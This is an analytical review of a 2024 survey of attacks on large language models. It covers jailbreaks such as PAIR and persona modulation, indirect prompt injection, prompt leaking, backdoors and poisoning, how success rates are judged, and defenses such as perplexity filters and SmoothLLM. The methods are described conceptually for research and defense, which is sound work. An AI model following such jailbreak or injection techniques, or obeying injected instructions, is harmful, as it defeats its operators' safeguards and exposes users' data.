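# "Breaking Down the Defenses": Chowdhury et al.'s survey of attacks on large language models

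## What the survey is and how it classifies attacks

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous amounts of text and answer a request by predicting, one piece at a time, the words likely to follow it. Developers train them further to refuse harmful requests, and companies build them into search engines, coding tools and customer service. An attacker may want to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse, turn a product built on it against its owner or users, or extract confidential information. By early 2024 researchers had published enough of these attacks that the field needed a classification, which *Breaking Down the Defenses* (Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues, 2024) set out to provide.

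The survey has seven authors: Arijit Ghosh Chowdhury of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Md Mofijul Islam of Amazon, Faysal Hossain Shezan of the University of Texas at Arlington, Vinija Jain of Stanford, Aman Chadha of Stanford and Amazon, and two people named Vaibhav Kumar, one at the University of California, Los Angeles and one at Georgia Tech. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a later survey, cites the work with only six authors, presumably because someone took the second Kumar for a duplicate. Chowdhury and colleagues posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 3 March 2024 and a revised one on 23 March. The arXiv record lists no journal or conference.

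Chowdhury et al. claim three contributions: a "novel taxonomy of attacks on LLMs" meant to help researchers navigate the field, a detailed account of existing attacks and countermeasures, and a discussion of open problems with directions for future research. These directions are real-time monitoring of model outputs, safety for models that take images as well as text, a standard benchmark for comparing attacks, and models whose workings people can explain. The taxonomy appears as a tree diagram in the body of the paper and as a summary table in the appendix, and the two do not always agree.

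### The basic terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should have made it refuse. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that the word comes from locked phones, which owners jailbreak to install software the maker has not authorized. If a developer trains a chatbot never to swear, a user who gets it to swear by casting it as a pirate in a play has jailbroken it.

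Prompt injection is text that makes a model or application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) includes a harmless test in which a model is asked to summarize three product reviews, and the attacker's text tells it to finish with a nonsense word. The attack works if the summary ends in that word. It doesn't have to bypass safety training, because nobody would train a model to refuse to write a nonsense word. When the attacker's text reaches the model through outside material, such as a web page or an email, the attack is called indirect prompt injection.

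Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted one in a model that names the emotion in short messages. When two everyday words were present, one in the instruction and one in the message, the model answered "joy" whatever the message expressed. It worked as well as before on ordinary messages, so its users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

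Researchers also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model's internals. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker has none and can only send inputs and read outputs.

Chowdhury and colleagues define their three main categories more loosely than this. They introduce jailbreaks as "strategies to exploit model vulnerabilities for unauthorized actions" and prompt injection as the manipulation of a model with "carefully designed malicious prompts". Most jailbreaks fit both descriptions. They don't define data poisoning. Before turning to the studies, they explain only that developers first train a model on a large body of text (pretraining) and then adapt it on a smaller one (fine-tuning), and that companies such as OpenAI now let customers do the fine-tuning. In practice the category includes almost anything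 that involves fine-tuning, which causes much of the trouble with the classification.

### The tree diagram

The root of the diagram, "Attacks on LLMs", splits into attack techniques and "mitigation", so defenses appear under attacks. The attack side has three branches, eleven boxes and 26 entries.

**Jailbreaks** fall into four categories. Query-based jailbreaking includes PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a request until the target model answers it, and "competing objectives", in which an attacker exploits conflicts between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. Prompt engineering includes DeepInception and ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside nested prompts. Cross-modal attacks include work by Qi and colleagues, who used doctored images to break a model's refusals, and a study that translated unsafe requests into languages with little training data. The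 translation study uses only text, so the category's heading in the running text, "Cross-Modal and Linguistic Attack Surfaces", fits better. Universal attacks have three entries: "Universal Jailbreaks on Aligned LLMs"; Tree of Attacks, an automated method; and persona modulation, which exploits a model's ability to imitate a character.

**Prompt injection** also has four boxes. The objective manipulation box contains PromptInject, a framework for replacing an application's goal with the attacker's; the indirect prompt injections that Abdelnabi and colleagues demonstrated on Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot; and Propane, a tool that optimizes prompts automatically. The box for prompt leaking, which means getting an application to reveal its operator's hidden instructions, contains only HouYi, an attack method. That category is too narrow for HouYi, because *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated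 Applications* (2023), which introduced it, reports two ways of exploiting an application, "prompt abuse" and "prompt leak". The malicious content generation box contains AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and Prompt Packer, which hides an attack in a combination of instructions. The training data manipulation box contains only ProAttack.

The text, however, has seven headings for prompt injection. The first four match the diagram, and the other three are attacks and defenses in applications built on LLMs, "prompt manipulation frameworks", and benchmarking. These three name a setting, a type of tool and a way of measuring rather than further kinds of attack. The text also groups some papers differently, putting Propane and Prompt Packer together under frameworks although the diagram has them in separate boxes. It classifies the work of Perez and Ribeiro, who wrote PromptInject,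 once as prompt injection and once as a jailbreak.

**Data poisoning** has three boxes. The PII extraction box covers getting a model to reveal personally identifiable information from its training data. It lists a method called Janus and a leakage study labeled "PII Scrubing" [sic]. The safety alignment bypass box lists four papers on how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. The backdoor box lists LoFT, AutoPoison, "Backdoor Activation Attacks" and "Composite Backdoor Attacks".

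The running text does not describe six of the diagram's 26 entries, so readers get only their names: competing objectives, DeepInception, the PII leakage study, a paper on removing GPT-4's protections by fine-tuning, and the two attacks at the end of the backdoor box.

The boxes also follow no single principle. The survey divides jailbreaks mostly by technique and prompt injections by the attacker's goal, except that "training data manipulation" describes how an attack reaches the model. The poisoning branch mixes aims (personal data, weakened refusals) with a mechanism (backdoors). The tree gives each paper one place, but a paper on an attack that enters through the training data and is triggered by a prompt could go in either of two branches, and the survey gives no rule for choosing.

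### The summary table

The appendix table covers 23 papers, with 8 under jailbreaks, 7 under prompt injection and 8 under data poisoning. All but one date from 2023. For each paper, Chowdhury and colleagues list the attacker's access, the attack strategy and the models tested. They list black-box access for 20 papers, gray-box for 6 and white-box for 4, counting seven papers under two types.

The survey has a gray-box column but doesn't define the term, which makes some of the marks hard to interpret. Janus, tested on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, has only a black-box mark, while the paper on removing GPT-4's protections by fine-tuning has both black-box and gray-box marks. In both cases the attacker retrains a model without seeing its parameters, which is more than a black-box attacker can usually do but less than full access.

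The text and the table also classify Qi and colleagues' work differently. The text gives it as an example of black-box attacks on "API-based models such as GPT-4", which outsiders can reach only through a company's service. The table marks it only as white-box. The table is more accurate, because they worked mainly with full access to a model's weights and tested black-box transfer only among three openly available models. Yet the same row lists GPT-4 among the models tested. Other rows leave out models that were tested. The row for ProAttack lists only GPT-Neo, although that paper's experiments also covered BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

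For strategy there are two columns, "prompt or response" and "model based", and neither gets an explanation.

For a reader who expects comparisons from a "comparative survey", the table's most serious omissions are success rates and defenses. Without success rates, readers cannot tell from it which attacks work better than others or against which models. It also leaves out all the filters and training methods in the diagram's mitigation branch. The table is therefore only an index to the literature, and an incomplete one, since it omits HouYi, AutoDAN and persona modulation, which are in the diagram.

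### Papers that fit their category badly

The clearest case is ProAttack, which Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) call a backdoor attack in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*. They describe backdoors as a form of data poisoning. The text classifiers they studied receive each sentence with a prompt, such as a question about the sentence's sentiment. From tampered training examples, the classifier learns to connect one wording of the prompt with one answer, and it gives that answer whenever the wording appears. The tampered examples are all correctly labeled, so checking the labels would not expose the attack. The attacker has to tamper with the training data, and the prompt is only the trigger. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless file the paper under prompt injection, in a box named "training data manipulation", a phrase that also describes data poisoning. Their own table suggests that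 the paper belongs elsewhere, since ProAttack is the only prompt-injection paper there marked for a model-based strategy but not a prompt-based one.

Chowdhury et al. had some excuse, because usage was unsettled. *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (2023) includes a class of "prompt-triggered" backdoors that covers malicious user input compromising a prompt, which sounds much like prompt injection. But there was little doubt that ProAttack was a backdoor attack, and *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey from three months after theirs, classifies it as one.

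The survey makes the opposite mistake with LoFT, a jailbreak that it lists among the backdoors. An attacker who cannot see inside a commercial model can develop an attack on a public stand-in and hope that it also works on the target. *LoFT* (Shah, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that this works better the more closely the stand-in resembles the target. Imitating the whole target would be impractical, so the attacker fine-tunes the stand-in to imitate it only on requests similar to the one they care about. The target's own training data and parameters don't change, and it contains no hidden trigger. It receives only a prompt that tries to get past its refusals, which makes the attack a jailbreak. The word "fine-tuning" in the title probably explains why the paper was placed among the backdoors. Here again the strategy column doesn't match the category, since it marks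 LoFT as prompt-based and not as model-based.

Janus is harder to classify. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, call it a privacy attack. A model's training data includes names and email addresses, but the model loses the ability to reproduce most of them as training continues, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that much of this information is still recoverable. An attacker who already has a few genuine pairs of names and addresses can fine-tune the model on them, and the tuned model then outputs other people's addresses. One could call this poisoning in a broad sense, since the attacker chooses training data to change a model's behavior. But poisoning usually means corrupting data that somebody else will train on, which harms the people who rely on the resulting model. The Janus attacker tunes a private copy and wants accurate answers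 from it. The people harmed are those whose details were in the original training data, and they may never use the model.

The box on safety alignment bypass raises a related difficulty. One of its papers, by a different team of Qi and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even when nobody tampers with anything. The diagram also presents two other papers in the box as attack techniques, although both are at least partly about protection. One proposes a dataset for safety tuning, and the other proposes a filter for fine-tuning data.

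Finally, the survey classifies AutoDAN as prompt injection, although *AutoDAN* (2023), by Xiaogeng Liu and three co-authors, introduces the method as a "stealthy jailbreak attack" meant to get past a model's refusals. The survey can classify it this way because its definitions are loose enough for a jailbreak to count as either type of attack.

The scheme has no category for some attacks, including model extraction, which means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. The survey comes closest when it remarks that HouYi could lead to "unauthorized imitation of services", but that concerns imitating an application built on a model, for which an attacker would want the operator's instructions. Privacy appears mainly as PII extraction, under data poisoning. Attackers can also seek personal data with prompts alone, and the survey later describes a study that used role-playing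 jailbreaks to extract private data through ChatGPT. Readers interested in privacy have to gather the material from several places, only one of which they can find through the diagram.

### Wrong citations in the diagram

Four of the 26 entries in the diagram cite the wrong paper, and a fifth very probably does. Readers can catch the errors on AutoDAN and ProAttack from the survey's reference list alone. The correct papers for the two backdoor entries are missing from that list.

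| Entry in the diagram | Paper cited there | Actual source |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Jailbreaks on Aligned LLMs | Qi and colleagues, on doctored images | Probably Zou and colleagues, on text suffixes |
| AutoDAN | The HouYi paper | *AutoDAN*, by Xiaogeng Liu and co-authors |
| ProAttack | The HouYi paper | Zhao and colleagues |
| Backdoor Activation Attacks | Bianchi and colleagues, on safety tuning | Wang and Shu; not in the reference list |
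| Composite Backdoor Attacks | Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, on forgetting unsafe examples | Huang and colleagues; not in the reference list |

The first row's citation of Qi and colleagues may be a mistake. The row's label closely resembles the title of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou, Wang and colleagues searched automatically for a string of characters that makes a model comply with many different requests when added to them. The survey's paragraph on universal attacks describes this kind of method and also doesn't cite their paper, although the summary table and a later part of the text do. But the citation could be deliberate, because Qi and colleagues write that a single image can "universally jailbreak" a model.

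The layout of the diagram makes that unlikely. Each of the five wrong citations matches the one in the same position in the box directly above. "Universal Jailbreaks" is first in its box and has the first citation under cross-modal attacks. AutoDAN, first in its box, has HouYi's citation, and so does ProAttack in the next box down. The third and fourth entries under backdoors have the same citations as the third and fourth under safety alignment bypass. Most likely someone built each box by copying the one before it, typed in new names, and did not always change the references.

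The paper behind the entry "Backdoor Activation Attacks" is hard to trace because its title has changed. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) cites it under the old title and credits Haoran Wang and Kai Shu. The current version is titled *Trojan Activation Attack* (2023). Even with the correct citation, the entry would be in the wrong category. The attacker in the paper lacks the resources to retrain a model and poisons no data. Instead, the attacker interferes with the model's internal signals while it is running, leaves its weights unchanged, and passes the compromised system on to others. Any input sets off the attack, so it lacks the chosen trigger that defines a backdoor.

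"Composite Backdoor Attacks" plainly belongs in the backdoor box, but its citation leads to a paper about something else. The paragraph under the same heading in the text covers only LoFT and AutoPoison, with no mention of a trigger.

The survey's text also has citation problems. Under the heading on applications, it credits HouYi to Yupei Liu and colleagues, but the method is the work of Yi Liu and colleagues. (The reference list has five 2023 papers with a first author named Liu, distinguished by letters, and lists a paper by Shen and colleagues twice.) The survey also calls AutoDAN "interpretable, gradient-based" and then describes a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm comes from the paper it cites, but the adjectives fit a different paper with the same name, *AutoDAN* (2023), whose subtitle begins "Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks". Anyone following up an entry from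 the diagram is better off searching for the method by name and then checking which paper of that name comes up.

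## The attack studies behind it, by how they were done

Chowdhury and colleagues cite more than thirty attack studies and ran no experiments of their own. They give a numerical success rate for only three. The two best prompts in a collection of jailbreaks worked 99% of the time, HouYi worked on 86.1% of applications, and Janus recovered up to 699 of 1,000 pieces of personal data. These figures mostly match the papers they come from, at least in the versions available in early 2024, but they measure different things because the researchers worked in different ways. The models tested have also long been superseded, so all the scores below are historical.

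### Automated tests on models

In an automated test, a program tries to get a model to answer each request on a fixed list of harmful ones, then passes the answers to a judge, usually another program. PAIR, introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, is typical. It uses a separate model to rewrite each request repeatedly, shows that model each reply and its score, and allows up to 90 queries per request.

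The survey reports that PAIR often needs fewer than twenty queries. The abstract of the PAIR paper's latest version, from July 2024, includes the same claim, but in the main results, on a list of 100 requests, only two models averaged fewer than twenty queries per success. They were Vicuna, a small open model, which averaged 10, and Claude Instant, where PAIR succeeded on just 3% of requests. The average was 23.7 for GPT-4, 33 for GPT-3.5 and 56 for Llama-2. The claim holds up better on 50 requests from an older list, AdvBench, where five of the seven models averaged under twenty.

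These averages also leave out failures, each of which uses the full 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, so each success took about 121 queries when failures are included.

Chowdhury et al. mention PAIR's successes on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, but not its poor results on other models. In the latest version of the PAIR paper, the attack succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2.1. The survey's table lists PaLM-2 among the models tested, which matches the 2023 version of the PAIR paper, but the current version has Gemini instead.

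A test like this can show that an attack works on a particular model within a particular budget, and others can repeat it while the model is available. Small differences in success rates mean little, though. Chao and colleagues report PAIR's success rate on Vicuna as 88% in one table and 93% in another, for what appears to be the same setup.

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) changed the settings that control how a model picks its next word, without rewording the prompts, and reported success rates above 95%. Chowdhury et al. give the size of the study (600 prompts and 11 models) but not this result. They classify the paper under "human red teaming", meaning attacks that people write by hand, but this attack tries different settings automatically. They also conclude that the method can easily break "LLMs", although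 the paper's title refers only to open-source ones.

The survey wrongly describes Tree of Attacks as appending specially chosen characters to a request, which is what Zou and colleagues did. Tree of Attacks is closer to PAIR. One model proposes several rewordings of the request, another discards any that are off-topic, and the search continues from the best of the rest.

Some of the other automated studies barely involve jailbreaks. For example, Casper and colleagues trained a model to elicit toxic text from GPT-2, which has no safety training to bypass.

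### Attacks on working applications

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* tested its attack, HouYi, on 36 applications from an online directory rather than on bare models. The researchers tried to make each application do five things its operator had not intended, such as revealing its hidden instructions or writing unrelated code. They made five attempts at each goal and checked the results by hand.

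The survey's 86.1% matches the paper. It is the share of applications (31 of 36) on which an attack succeeded at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. This generous counting makes little difference here, because attacks on a vulnerable application usually succeeded every time. Leaving aside the hidden instructions, 587 of 620 attempts on the 31 vulnerable applications succeeded.

Only 13 of the 36 applications revealed hidden instructions, partly because some had none. Chowdhury and colleagues present HouYi as a prompt-leaking attack, so this is arguably the more relevant figure, but they don't give it.

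Developing the method on ten of the same applications did not inflate the rate, since the team broke eight of those ten and 23 of the other 26. The rate is more questionable because some of the successes are not clearly attacks. In a pilot study, the team discounted its successes on two chatbots because answering users' questions is what a chatbot is for, but the main results count both chatbots as vulnerable.

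This design has the advantage of testing the whole product, including any filters and formatting rules around the model. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, which is better evidence of a real flaw than any automated judge can provide. But nobody can repeat the study, because the paper names only three of the products and companies change their products all the time.

### Attacks written by people

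In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and various websites. The August 2023 version, which the survey used, has 6,387 prompts, of which 666 are jailbreaks. The other 90% are ordinary prompts, collected for comparison. The survey mistakenly describes the whole set as "6,387 malicious prompts", and reports that they were tested in 13 forbidden scenarios.

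The 99% figure was correct at the time, for two prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The revised version came out in May 2024, two months after the survey. It covers 1,405 jailbreaks from a full year, and its headline result is that five prompts reached 95% on both models. The lower figure doesn't mean that jailbreaks had become weaker, because the researchers had drawn a new sample of 55 prompts from the 11 largest families. On GPT-3.5 alone, the best of these reached 99.8% and the average was 68.5%.

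The survey leaves out the baseline needed to interpret that average. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the "forbidden" questions without a jailbreak. The researchers took their scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, which covered legal, financial and health advice as well as malware and fraud, and the models of the time readily answered many such questions. On questions about political lobbying, some jailbreaks made refusals more likely.

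A collection of prompts found online can show what people try in practice and how long those prompts survive, which a laboratory test cannot. The oldest of the five most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. But people mostly share prompts that work, so a collection can't show how hard it is to break a model from scratch.

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied a smaller collection of 78 prompts from a single website. The survey reports this number correctly.

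Two other teams got people to write new attacks by turning the task into a game. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, ran a competition in which about 2,800 people tried to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The survey's "over 600k adversarial prompts" is correct, but the total combines two very different sets:

- 560,161 prompts that people tried out in a practice area, of which 7.7% worked
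- 41,596 prompts that they submitted for points, of which 83.2% worked

The second rate is higher mainly because competitors submitted what had already worked in practice. Neither rate is a general success rate for prompt injection. The practice results also don't show which model was safest. The rates for the three models were almost identical, at 7% to 8%, but competitors chose their own targets, and the organizers gave double points for beating ChatGPT because it had proved harder in early trials.

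In *Tensor Trust* (2023), players protected a pretend account by giving a model instructions, and other players wrote messages to try to make the model grant access. The survey gives no figures for the study, and its table lists only Llama-2 and CodeLlama as the models tested, although the game ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Both games are easy to score because a computer can check for a phrase without judging harm, but the phrase itself is harmless. Schulhoff and colleagues argue that someone who can force a model to print an arbitrary phrase may also be able to force it to print something toxic. That is plausible, but a model may have had a lot of training against toxic text and none against printing a silly sentence.

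The survey's section on human attackers also includes older work on other kinds of systems. Wallace and colleagues had trivia enthusiasts write questions to fool question-answering programs, and Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to fool a classifier of violent text. These studies are useful precedents for the method, but they provide little evidence about chatbots.

### Fine-tuning experiments

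The last group of researchers trained a model further and compared its behavior before and after. According to the survey, GPT-3.5 revealed none of 1,000 targeted pieces of personal data before fine-tuning and 650 after fine-tuning on ten examples. The Janus method, which gives the study its name, raised the number to 699, so nearly all of the effect came from ordinary fine-tuning.

A before-and-after comparison is good evidence that fine-tuning caused the change, but weaker evidence about what the model remembered. Many organizations build email addresses from people's names following a regular pattern, and a model that has learned the pattern can guess an address it never saw. A count of correct answers doesn't separate these guesses from remembered addresses.

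Qi and colleagues, in their fine-tuning paper, used the same design to measure refusals. The survey reports their finding that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals, but leaves out that the loss was smaller than with harmful data. Ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer service records has some reason to worry, but much less than if the data were harmful.

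The survey's table also wrongly lists GPT-3.5 as the model that Lukas and colleagues tested for leaks of personal data. They used versions of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, which they had fine-tuned on legal, medical and email text.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Each percentage is a share of something different, so the jailbreaks at 99% were not necessarily more dangerous than HouYi at 86.1%.

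| Study | Rate | What counts as a success | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, first version | 99% | The model answers a forbidden question | Attempts with one of the two best prompts |
| HouYi | 86.1% | The application does something unintended at least once | 36 applications |
| Janus | 69.9% | The model gives a correct personal detail | 1,000 targets |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | 7.7% or 83.2% | The model prints a set phrase or key | Prompts tried, or prompts submitted |
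| Chao and colleagues | 0% to 88% | A safety classifier calls the answer harmful | 100 requests, with up to 90 queries each |

Studies that measure the same thing can get very different results if they use different requests or model versions. Chao and colleagues ran Zou and colleagues' attack on Llama-2 with two lists of requests. It succeeded on 54% of one list and 2% of the other, though the two runs also used different numbers of queries. Chao and colleagues also tried ten popular human-written jailbreaks on a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and these worked 3% of the time on average. Shen and colleagues' best prompts had worked more than 95% of the time on the March 2023 version. Some of that gap comes from the choice of prompts and questions, but OpenAI had also had ten months to fix the problem.

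The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The same effect appeared in the competition, where more than nine in ten practice prompts failed, yet competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within days.

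An attack's measured success rate also depends on how its answers are judged. Suppose that an attack produces 20 answers. Eight are refusals that begin with an apology, five give the harmful information, six agree to help but contain nothing useful, and one apologizes and then gives the harmful information anyway. A judge that counts every answer without an apology as a success gives the attack 11 of 20, or 55%. A judge that counts only answers with harmful information gives it 6 of 20, or 30%. If a second attack produces nine harmful answers without apologies and 11 refusals with them, both judges give it 45%, so which attack scores higher depends on the judge.

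Real judges disagree by even more than this. Chao and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts and answers to three human experts and six automated judges. They published error rates rather than totals, but the totals can be worked out from them:

| Judge | Jailbreaks counted among the same 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Majority of three human experts | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 49 |
| List of refusal phrases | 49 |
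| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 36 |
| Llama Guard | 27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 |
| Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' classifier | 13 |

So a researcher could have reported anything from 13% to 49% for the same attack. The agreement between GPT-4 and the list of phrases is partly luck, since the list misjudged 20 answers and GPT-4 misjudged 12. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for their main results because it rarely labels a harmless answer a jailbreak. But it also missed nearly half of the real jailbreaks, so their published rates may well be too low.

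### The call for a benchmark

Chowdhury and colleagues raise this problem, asking how to reliably tell whether one attack is more effective than another. They call for a standard benchmark large and fast enough for companies to use. They cite one existing attempt to evaluate jailbreaks and judge current frameworks insufficient for practical use.

They seem to have missed two that appeared in February 2024, weeks before their survey. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, using the same requests and the same judge for all of them. They also fixed the length of the answers because they had found that it affects the success rate. Souly, Lu and colleagues built *StrongREJECT* around the cheerful but useless answers in the example above. Its judge scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused.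 By this measure, many jailbreaks were much less effective than their inventors had reported.

JailbreakBench followed in the spring, from a team that included several of PAIR's authors. It lists 100 requests in ten categories of harm, which they later used to retest PAIR. The method's success rate on GPT-4 was 48% on these requests, compared with 62% on the AdvBench requests.

These benchmarks cover jailbreaks, but prompt injection needed its own because the damage usually comes from what an application does rather than what it writes. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues gave models simulated email, banking and travel tools, planted hostile instructions in the material the models read, and checked whether the models carried out the attacker's goal. Success can therefore be checked objectively, as in the prompt-hacking games, but the consequences are more realistic.

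In October 2025 the industry consortium MLCommons released a draft jailbreak benchmark that measures how far a model's safety score falls under attack. Measuring the fall accounts for questions a model would answer even without an attack, as GPT-3.5 did with 41% of the questions in Shen and colleagues' results.

The field therefore has several benchmarks rather than the single standard that the survey wanted. Within any one of them, a comparison between two attacks is far more meaningful than a comparison between the percentages in the survey. But a benchmark can fix the requests, the judge and the number of attempts only for the attacks that people run on it. It can't say how well a patient attacker would do with a method designed for one particular model.

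## What it says about defenses, and what later tests found

Chowdhury and colleagues divide defenses into external and internal ones. External defenses put filters or guards around a model, so it doesn't need retraining. Internal defenses train the model itself to refuse or resist attacks.

Chowdhury et al. further divide external defenses into those against "gradient-based" jailbreaks, where a program searches for a string of characters to add to a request, and those against "manual" ones. PAIR and Tree of Attacks fit neither category of attack, since they produce ordinary prose automatically and without gradients. The division is also little help in judging what a defense can stop, because a filter that checks content doesn't depend on who or what wrote the prompt.

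### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a simple filter against added strings. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), the formula is:

log perplexity = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) over all *n* tokens

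Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Fluent text has low perplexity because grammar and subject matter make the next word fairly predictable. An attack program chooses characters for their effect on the target model, not their meaning, so the result usually looks like gibberish and has high perplexity.

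A long request can hide a short string of improbable tokens, however. If ninety tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10 and the next ten each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the overall perplexity is only about 20. Jain and colleagues therefore also checked prompts in windows of ten tokens.

On five small open models, at most 1% of prompts containing Zou and colleagues' strings got past either version of the filter. But the windowed version flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, which Jain and colleagues consider too many for a filter that blocks whatever it flags. The filter doesn't stop harmful requests in plain English, because Jain and colleagues set its threshold to let them through. It is also of little use against attacks such as AutoDAN, which produce fluent text.

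They also had another model paraphrase each prompt before the target saw it. This can disrupt an attack string that works only in its exact form, but Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it can also change what an honest user asked for.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fragility. The method makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. An automated judge sorts the answers into harmful and harmless, and the user receives one from the larger group. The survey incorrectly describes this majority vote as averaging the responses.

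Suppose that there are five copies and that each independently resists the attack with probability 0.8. The majority resists if three, four or five copies do:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Majority voting strengthens whichever tendency the copies already have. If each copy resisted with probability 0.3, the majority would resist with probability 0.16, so voting would help the attacker.

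Treating the copies' results as independent is an idealization, because although the random changes are independent, all the copies come from the same prompt and go to the same model. An attack that depends on a prompt's meaning can survive a few typos, and if it survives them in one copy, it will probably survive them in the others. If 80% of attack prompts fail in every copy and 20% succeed in every copy, the average copy resists with probability 0.8 and so does the majority, so voting doesn't improve resistance.

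In the paper's June 2024 version, SmoothLLM with more than six copies reduced the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and about 50% on Llama-2. It was less effective against PAIR, as one would expect, because PAIR's attacks are written in ordinary sentences. PAIR's success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. SmoothLLM also needs ten times as many queries when it uses ten copies, and its typos make ordinary answers worse. In one setting, Llama-2's accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

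For comparison, Robey and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on the same models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This weakens the survey's objection that perplexity filters may not be feasible for black-box models, because the operator can calculate perplexity with a different model.

### Filters that judge content

The remaining external defenses check the content of prompts or answers. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Adversarial Prompt Shield, a small classifier trained on toxic comments, hostile conversations and artificially noisy dialogue. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a larger classifier, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fine-tuned to check both prompts and answers against a list of risks that operators can adapt. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes a toolkit for writing rules about how an application may behave, and recommends that operators test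 their rules thoroughly before release.

*LLM Self Defense* (2023) describes self-examination, in which a language model checks whether an answer is harmful before the user sees it. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports good results for a similar method, but notes that the earlier study did not thoroughly test its method on attack prompts across many models.

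### Internal defenses

All three of the survey's internal defenses come from one model family, which Meta describes in *Llama 2* (2023). In supervised safety fine-tuning, Meta trained the model on hostile prompts paired with safe answers. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores answers and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. Llama 2 had a separate scoring model for safety.

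In the last method, context distillation, developers put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a prompt. They then fine-tune the model on the resulting answers without the instruction, so that it learns to behave as if the instruction were always there. The survey doesn't mention that Meta used the safety scoring model's scores to decide whether to apply this method to each example.

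Internal defenses add little computation to each answer, but anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to remove them. The survey cites a fine-tuning study by Qi and colleagues that is good evidence of this, but discusses it only under data poisoning and doesn't mention the problem when recommending safety training.

### A comparison without numbers

Chowdhury and colleagues compare defenses only in words. They say that methods based on features such as perplexity are more direct and need less retraining, while classifiers offer "a more nuanced understanding" and may be more accurate. They don't give a success rate, false-alarm rate or cost for any defense, although some figures were available, such as Jain and colleagues' figures on false alarms. They also cite no test that ran two defenses under the same conditions.

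The mitigation section also deals almost entirely with jailbreaks. For prompt injection, the survey briefly mentions stop sequences (strings at which a model stops writing) and output checks, both in its account of PromptInject. This gives a company almost nothing it can use to protect an email assistant from hostile messages. For poisoning, the survey covers the safety-tuning dataset and the data filter that it lists among the attacks. It describes no way to detect a backdoor in a finished model.

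### Can a filter judge meaning?

The account of external defenses ends with a theoretical objection to filters that judge text by its meaning. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory. By this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Language models can write programs, so no filter can correctly sort everything they might write into harmful and harmless.

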